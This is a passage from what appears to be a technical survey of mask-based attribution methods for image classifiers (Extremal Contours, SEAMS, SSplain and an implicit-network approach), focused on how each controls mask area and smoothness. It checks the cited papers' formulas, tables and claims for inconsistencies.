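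The survey argues more broadly that every attribution method rests on assumptions, such as what replaces a missing feature, and that researchers should report these assumptions along with the map. By that standard, the caption "the best 10% of the picture" is incomplete for a TorchRay mask unless it also gives the score, the objective, the blur width, the disc radius and the share of the photograph that the mask actually covers.

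## Extremal Contours, SEAMS and SSplain: other ways to control area

Extremal Perturbations still needs a weight because the program adds the ranked area loss to the score. Extremal Contours, which Karimzadeh and colleagues published in November 2025, returns to an area penalty but adjusts its weight automatically during the search.

### An outline instead of a grid

Karimzadeh and colleagues object that pixel masks often come out fragmented and need strong smoothing. Their mask is the inside of a single closed outline, which has a centre and a radius for every direction θ:

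r(θ) = r₀ + s · tanh(Re Σ w_k exp(ikθ)),  with k from 1 to K

The basic radius is r₀, and the k-th Fourier term adds a wave that repeats k times around the outline. The first wave mostly shifts the circle sideways, the second stretches it into an oval, and later ones add finer bumps. Each w_k is a complex number that sets the height and orientation of its wave. With K = 5, the outline needs 13 numbers: two for the centre, one for r₀ and ten for the waves.

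Tanh keeps the sum between −1 and 1, so the radius never differs from r₀ by more than s. The program sets s to the smaller of r₀ − 0.1 and 1 − r₀, in units where the image is 2 wide. On a 224-pixel image, the radius therefore stays between about 11 and 112 pixels.

This mask cannot break up into speckles, and it cannot have holes. Every point inside it must also be visible from the centre in a straight line, which rules out shapes such as a horseshoe. The mask value falls from 1 inside the outline to 0 outside it across a soft edge. (The printed formula has a reversed sign and would give 0 inside.)

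The method compares embeddings instead of using a class score. An embedding is the list of numbers that a network computes for a picture just before it chooses a category. The program computes one for the original photograph (e_o), one for the photograph with only the outline's inside sharp (e_p), and one with only the inside blurred (e_d). It then minimises this loss:

L = −cos(e_p, e_o) + cos(e_d, e_o) + λ_a · area + λ_r · Σ k² |w_k|²

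The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The last term is the smoothness penalty. It is 25 times as large for a wave with k = 5 as for an equally high wave with k = 1, and it is zero for a plain circle.

An embedding describes everything the network has detected in the picture, so the outline doesn't explain any particular category. But using an embedding lets the method work on networks without class scores, such as DINO, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled pictures.

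### An area weight that adjusts itself

Karimzadeh and colleagues recompute the area weight at every step:

λ_a = min(5, 1 / (1 − cos(e_p, e_o)))

| Similarity of the kept image to the original | 1 / (1 − similarity) | Weight λ_a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 |

As before, the weight determines how much the rest of the loss must fall for the outline to grow. To grow by another 1% of the picture, the outline must lower the rest of the loss by at least 0.05 at a similarity of 0.9, and by at least 0.01 at a similarity of 0.

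The paper states that the weight "increases when the preserved embedding diverges from the original", but under the formula it decreases. The same sentence adds that the method requires compactness only once the outline preserves the embedding. This matches the formula, so "increases" is probably a slip.

The paper justifies an area weight of 1 with the mean value theorem. If the similarity rises from 0 to 1 as the area grows from zero to the whole image, the average slope is 1, so the curve must have that slope somewhere. This argument doesn't extend to the cap of 5, which the paper adds to balance the terms of the loss.

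A simplified example shows when the cap matters. Suppose the similarity of the kept image is 1 − exp(−a/s) at area a, so it reaches 0.63 when a = s. If we ignore the deleted image and the smoothness penalty, the search settles at the area where the slope of this curve equals the area weight. The table gives the resulting areas for three photographs and three caps.

| Area at which similarity reaches 0.63 | Cap of 2 | Cap of 5 | Cap of 10 |
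|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.4% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 16.1% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 25% | 17.3% | 17.3% | 17.3% |

The cap has no effect on the third photograph, where the network needs a large region. On the first photograph, where a small region is enough, the search ends at a weight of exactly 5, as if the weight had been fixed in advance.

The automatic weight also makes outlines harder to compare between photographs. With a cap of 5, the first photograph's outline reaches a similarity of 0.90 and the third's only 0.50, because the search penalized area by a different amount in each. The size of an outline alone doesn't show how much of the picture the network needs.

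### A target area for the outline

Karimzadeh and colleagues also describe a fixed-area version, which replaces the area penalty with λ_a · |area − α*|, where α* is the target area.

The area target works only if the penalty weight is large enough. When the outline is larger than the target, the new penalty grows with area at the same rate as the ordinary one. So if the ordinary search settles on 15% of the picture, a search with a 5% target and the same automatic weight will also settle on 15%. A 30% target works, because beyond 15% the penalty for extra area exceeds its benefit. With a weight of at most 5, the target can set a minimum size but not always a maximum. TorchRay avoids this by raising its weight into the thousands.

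The paper doesn't give the weight it used for this version. It shows outlines for one photograph at targets from 10% to 70%, and they look like the lines on a contour map. We can learn little about the network from the shapes at the upper end, because the largest disc the outline can form covers 78.5% of the picture. A 70% outline has to fill 89% of that disc, so it must be close to a circle.

Plotting the class probability against the target area gives a curve like the one for the porcupine in 2019. As the area grows, the probability rises when the network receives only the region and falls when the region is blurred. Karimzadeh and colleagues also plot average results for circles at random positions as a control. Any region preserves more as it grows, so the curve for the optimised outlines is informative only where it differs from the curve for random circles.

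### Comparison with the 2019 masks

The experiments used ResNet-50 and DINO on 100 single-object ImageNet photographs and 100 COCO photographs. The main measure was relevance mass, the share of a map's total value that falls inside the labelled object. The table compares the outlines with the 2019 smooth masks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Photographs | Network | Extremal Contours | 2019 smooth masks |
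|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | ResNet-50 | 0.602 (0.537–0.666) | 0.514 (0.443–0.585) |
| COCO | DINO | 0.652 (0.586–0.718) | 0.538 (0.469–0.608) |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.779 (0.706–0.852) | 0.806 (0.738–0.874) |
| ImageNet | DINO | 0.814 (0.745–0.883) | 0.758 (0.683–0.833) |

The outlines had the higher average in three of the four comparisons, but the intervals overlap in all four. A paired test might still find a difference, since both methods explained the same photographs, but the paper doesn't report such a test. The abstract claims a gain of over 15% on DINO. The gain over the 2019 masks is 21% on COCO and 7% on ImageNet.

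Judging by the sparseness scores, the outlines covered about 16% of the picture on COCO with ResNet-50 and 10% to 15% in the other three cases, while the 2019 masks covered about 9%. A larger region usually includes more background, which lowers relevance mass. The outlines' advantage on COCO is therefore more impressive than it looks, and their small deficit on ImageNet may come from size alone.

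The evidence on faithfulness, measured by whether removing the highlighted regions changes the prediction, is weaker. For DINO on ImageNet, the paper's main table gives the outlines a score of 0.045 and the 2019 masks −0.052, and the abstract cites the outlines' positive scores as a strength. But the appendix, which repeats the results with confidence intervals, gives −0.033 for the outlines and 0.010 for the masks. All the appendix's intervals for DINO include zero, so the test doesn't distinguish between the methods.

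### More than two free choices

Karimzadeh and colleagues write that their method has "only two major free choices", the starting centre and the smoothness weight λ_r. All nine starting centres led to the same object. So did a range of values of λ_r, though large values gave near-circles and small values gave irregular boundaries. These results are reassuring, but the paper shows them only as pictures, without measuring how far the outlines differ, and it doesn't give the value of λ_r used elsewhere.

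The cap of 5 can also determine the area, as the example above shows. The number of Fourier terms matters too, and it is 5 in the main experiments and 20 in the smoothness sweep. The paper's test of the blur width was too weak to show whether it matters.

The mask's edge also sharpens during the search, as a schedule raises a parameter τ from 1 to 100. The mask falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over a distance of about 4.4/τ. At τ = 1 this is over twice the width of the picture, so the mask is 0.62 at the centre and still 0.29 in the corners. At τ = 100 the edge is about 5 pixels wide, compared with roughly 20 pixels for a 2019 mask.

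However, the search stops early once the loss no longer falls, and the schedule for τ depends on the planned number of steps. The paper's convergence plots run to 5,000 steps, with most searches settling after about 1,000. If a search was planned for 5,000 steps but stopped at 1,000, τ would have reached only about 10, and the edge would be about 47 pixels wide. The area penalty covers only the space inside the outline, so a good deal of detail outside it would reach the network without adding to the penalty.

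The limits on the radius help explain the method's main failure. Karimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that it favours rounded shapes and captures elongated objects poorly, even with several outlines. An outline is always at least 22 pixels wide at its centre on a 224-pixel photograph. When r₀ is 0.2, for a region covering about 3% of the picture, the radius can vary only between 0.1 and 0.3. A region that small can't be much more than three times as long as it is wide, however low the smoothness weight in the loss.

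Using several outlines means also choosing how many to use. The program adds up their areas separately, so it counts any overlap twice, which favors outlines that are spread out. In one of the published examples, four outlines still failed to cover the objects.

### One network for every area

Karimzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to make masks vary smoothly with area, *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, by Michal Byra and Henrik Skibbe. The 2019 method searches separately for each area, so its masks can jump from one area to the next. To avoid this, Byra and Skibbe train a new small network for each photograph, with the target area as one of its inputs. During 4,000 rounds of training, the program keeps drawing new target areas between 2.5% and 20%, so the network learns the whole range at once. This takes about three minutes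 per photograph.

Byra and Skibbe keep the ranked area loss, but they give it a weight of 1 and maximise a softmax probability. Because their loss is averaged, exceeding the target by 1% of the picture adds a penalty of only 0.01. If the probability rises from near 0 to near 1 as the mask grows to 20% of the picture, each extra 1% raises the probability by about 0.05 on average, five times the penalty. By this calculation, the masks for small targets should be too large. The paper reports that the actual area rises more consistently with the target than in the 2019 method, which is possible even if the actual and target areas don't match.

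Byra and Skibbe measured precision, the share of the mask that lies on the labelled object, on ResNet-50. On 752 ImageNet photographs with detailed outlines, their method scored 0.68 and Extremal Perturbations 0.63. On 2,230 difficult PASCAL VOC photographs, where the labels are only boxes, their method scored 0.44 and Extremal Perturbations 0.46, a difference that was not statistically significant.

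More importantly, the mask isn't always unique. Retraining the small network from different random values sometimes gave a plausible mask that didn't overlap with the first. Byra and Skibbe then searched for such alternatives by penalising overlap with earlier masks. For a photograph of a boat, successive masks covered parts of the boat and then the water and sky. Average precision fell from 0.68 for the first mask to 0.42 for the second and 0.30 for the third. Fixing the area makes two masks comparable, but when several regions score almost equally well, the random starting values can still determine which one the user sees.

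### SEAMS: an area that the search learns

In SEAMS, which Trędowicz and colleagues published in July 2026, the area is one of the numbers that the search adjusts. Each pixel has a positive value u, and the program converts these values into a mask:

m = α · u / mean(u), with anything above 1 cut to 1

The values average α before any above 1 are cut to 1, so the area can't exceed α, which Trędowicz and colleagues call the budget. Take ten pixels and a budget of 0.2. If two pixels share the total equally, each gets a mask value of 1 and the mask uses the whole budget. If one pixel has the whole total, the formula gives it 2, the program cuts this to 1, and half the budget goes unused. Because the total is fixed before the cut, raising one pixel's value lowers the others, and the masks usually end up nearly binary without a ranked loss.

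The program minimises the squared difference between the network's outputs for the masked and original pictures, plus 2α, where the 2 is a penalty weight like λ in 2017. If the output is a class probability, the search stops when the shortfall from the original probability, multiplied by the rate at which probability rises with area (as a fraction of the picture), equals 1. For example, if each extra 1% of the picture adds 0.2 to the probability, the search stops 0.05 below the original, but if each 1% adds only 0.05, it stops 0.2 below.

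Trędowicz and colleagues use the same weight for every network and every kind of output, and report no tests of other values. The table gives the average final budget on ten photographs, as a share of the picture. ConvNeXt is a family of convolutional networks, and patch tokens are the separate descriptions a network computes for each part of the picture.

| Output to preserve | ViT-S/16 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Base |
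|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Embedding | 8.6% | 11.3% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Patch tokens | 6.3% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 8.5% |

The same weight of 2 gives areas from 1.0% to 11.3%, perhaps because preserving a whole embedding requires more of the picture than preserving one probability. But squared differences between embeddings and between probabilities are also in different units, so that weight is stricter in some cells of the table than in others. These results can't separate the two explanations.

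The area also depends on how long the search runs. The budget starts at 25%, and the Adam algorithm, with a learning rate of 0.01, limits how far it can move at each step. After 50 steps, the budget can't have fallen much below 17%, whatever the weight. After 200 steps, it can have reached about 4%. Trędowicz and colleagues measured how much class probability remains when only the top 10% of pixels are kept. It was 79.6% after both 50 and 200 steps, but 73.1% after 500. They explain that longer searches give smaller masks, which rank fewer pixels. Stopping early therefore gives a larger region as well as a rougher one.

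The budget α also affects the strength of the perturbation, which is weaker for smaller masks. SEAMS fills the hidden area with a mixture of blur and a distorted copy of the photograph, and α is the copy's share of the mixture. At the starting budget, the copy makes up a quarter of the filling. At a budget of 1.7%, the filling is almost pure blur, which disrupts the network less.

The blur helps. For masks that preserved a class probability on ten photographs, the average probability was 0.934 with a blurred background and 0.682 with a grey one. For a photograph of a coucal, a kind of bird, the probabilities were 1.000 and 0.261. Trędowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the masks rely on the coarse colours and shapes in the blur. It would be misleading to say that the network needs only the 1% or 2% of the picture inside the mask, because it also needs the blurred rest.

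SEAMS gives every pixel its own value and has no smoothness penalty. It discourages artefacts by randomly cropping, rotating, blurring and recolouring the masked picture at every step. Trędowicz and colleagues tested the masks on a second network to check whether they depend on quirks of the first. The best 10% of pixels for ViT-S/16 preserved 58.8% of the class probability on ViT-S/16 and 53.6% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, where a random scatter of pixels preserved 43.9%. Most of the effect carries over to ConvNeXt-Tiny, but the margin over random pixels there is a modest 9.7 percentage points.

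Masks from five random seeds overlapped by 52% to 62% of their combined area, depending on the network and the output. Two equal-sized masks with this overlap share about two thirds to three quarters of their pixels. The paper calls the masks stable, which is fair compared with masks from different networks, which overlapped by under 15%.

SEAMS did much better than Extremal Perturbations on both tests in the earlier comparison, with 68.1 and 74.2 on ViT-B/16 against 55.7 and 23.7. But when the most important pixels were removed first, iGOS++ lowered the class probability more than SEAMS did, with averages of 27.4 and 39.7. SEAMS searches for a region that is enough by itself, so it can leave out duplicate evidence that a deletion test must also remove.

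### SSplain: a limit on size and a weight on smoothness

*SSplain*, from December 2025, explains classifiers that detect retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, from images that show only the retina's blood vessels on a black background. The method allows mask values above zero only on vessel pixels, and by default on at most half of them. It still encourages smoothness with a weighted total variation penalty.

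A limit on the number of non-zero values gives no useful gradient, so the program repeats three steps:

1. It adjusts the mask by gradient descent to reduce the classification error and the roughness, while pulling it towards two copies of itself.
2. It sets all but the largest values in the first copy to zero, up to the allowed number, and cuts the second copy to the range from 0 to 1.
3. It adds any remaining difference between the mask and the copies to a running total, which strengthens the pull next time.

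After 50 rounds, the program returns the mask from the first step. Only the first copy is certain to stay within the limit, and the mask may exceed it if the pull hasn't brought it close enough to that copy. The strength of the pull is another setting, with a value of 0.01.

The smoothness weight is 0.00001 for the retina pictures, 0.001 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.0001 for FMNIST (clothing). Picture size explains part of this hundredfold range, because a boundary on a picture 224 pixels wide has about eight times as many pixels as the same boundary on one 28 pixels wide. But the digits and the clothes are the same size and go through the same type of network, and their weights still differ tenfold. *SSplain* tests the smoothness penalty only by switching it on and off. Combining it with the size limit gave the best results, but the experiment doesn't show how much the exact weight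 matters.

Methods for time series also treat area and smoothness separately. Crabbé and van der Schaar reuse the ranked area loss and add a separately weighted penalty on jumps between time steps. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) combines a chosen sparsity level with total variation.

The size limit was tested more fully, at 75%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 10% of the vessel pixels. Limits below 50% gave worse insertion and deletion results, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier needs half the vessels. Both tests add or remove pixels in order of importance, and a mask with only 10% non-zero values leaves the other 90% tied at zero. The tests may therefore favour large masks for the same reason that longer searches scored worse in SEAMS.

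Starting the mask from each pixel's brightness gave better results on every measure than starting with all vessel pixels at 1, although the two searches also ran for different lengths (50 and 400 rounds).

In the paper's comparison, Extremal Perturbations gets a target area equal to half the number of vessel pixels but can place it anywhere in the picture, and it often selects background. A further test removes the vessel restriction from *SSplain* too, gives both methods a 5% area and replaces hidden pixels with black. Extremal Perturbations again selects background and *SSplain* does not. Background pixels in this test are already black, so keeping or hiding them doesn't change the score, and only the ranked area loss determines whether the mask includes them. That loss requires the full 5% even if fewer pixels would be enough, whereas *SSplain* sets only a maximum and can select less.
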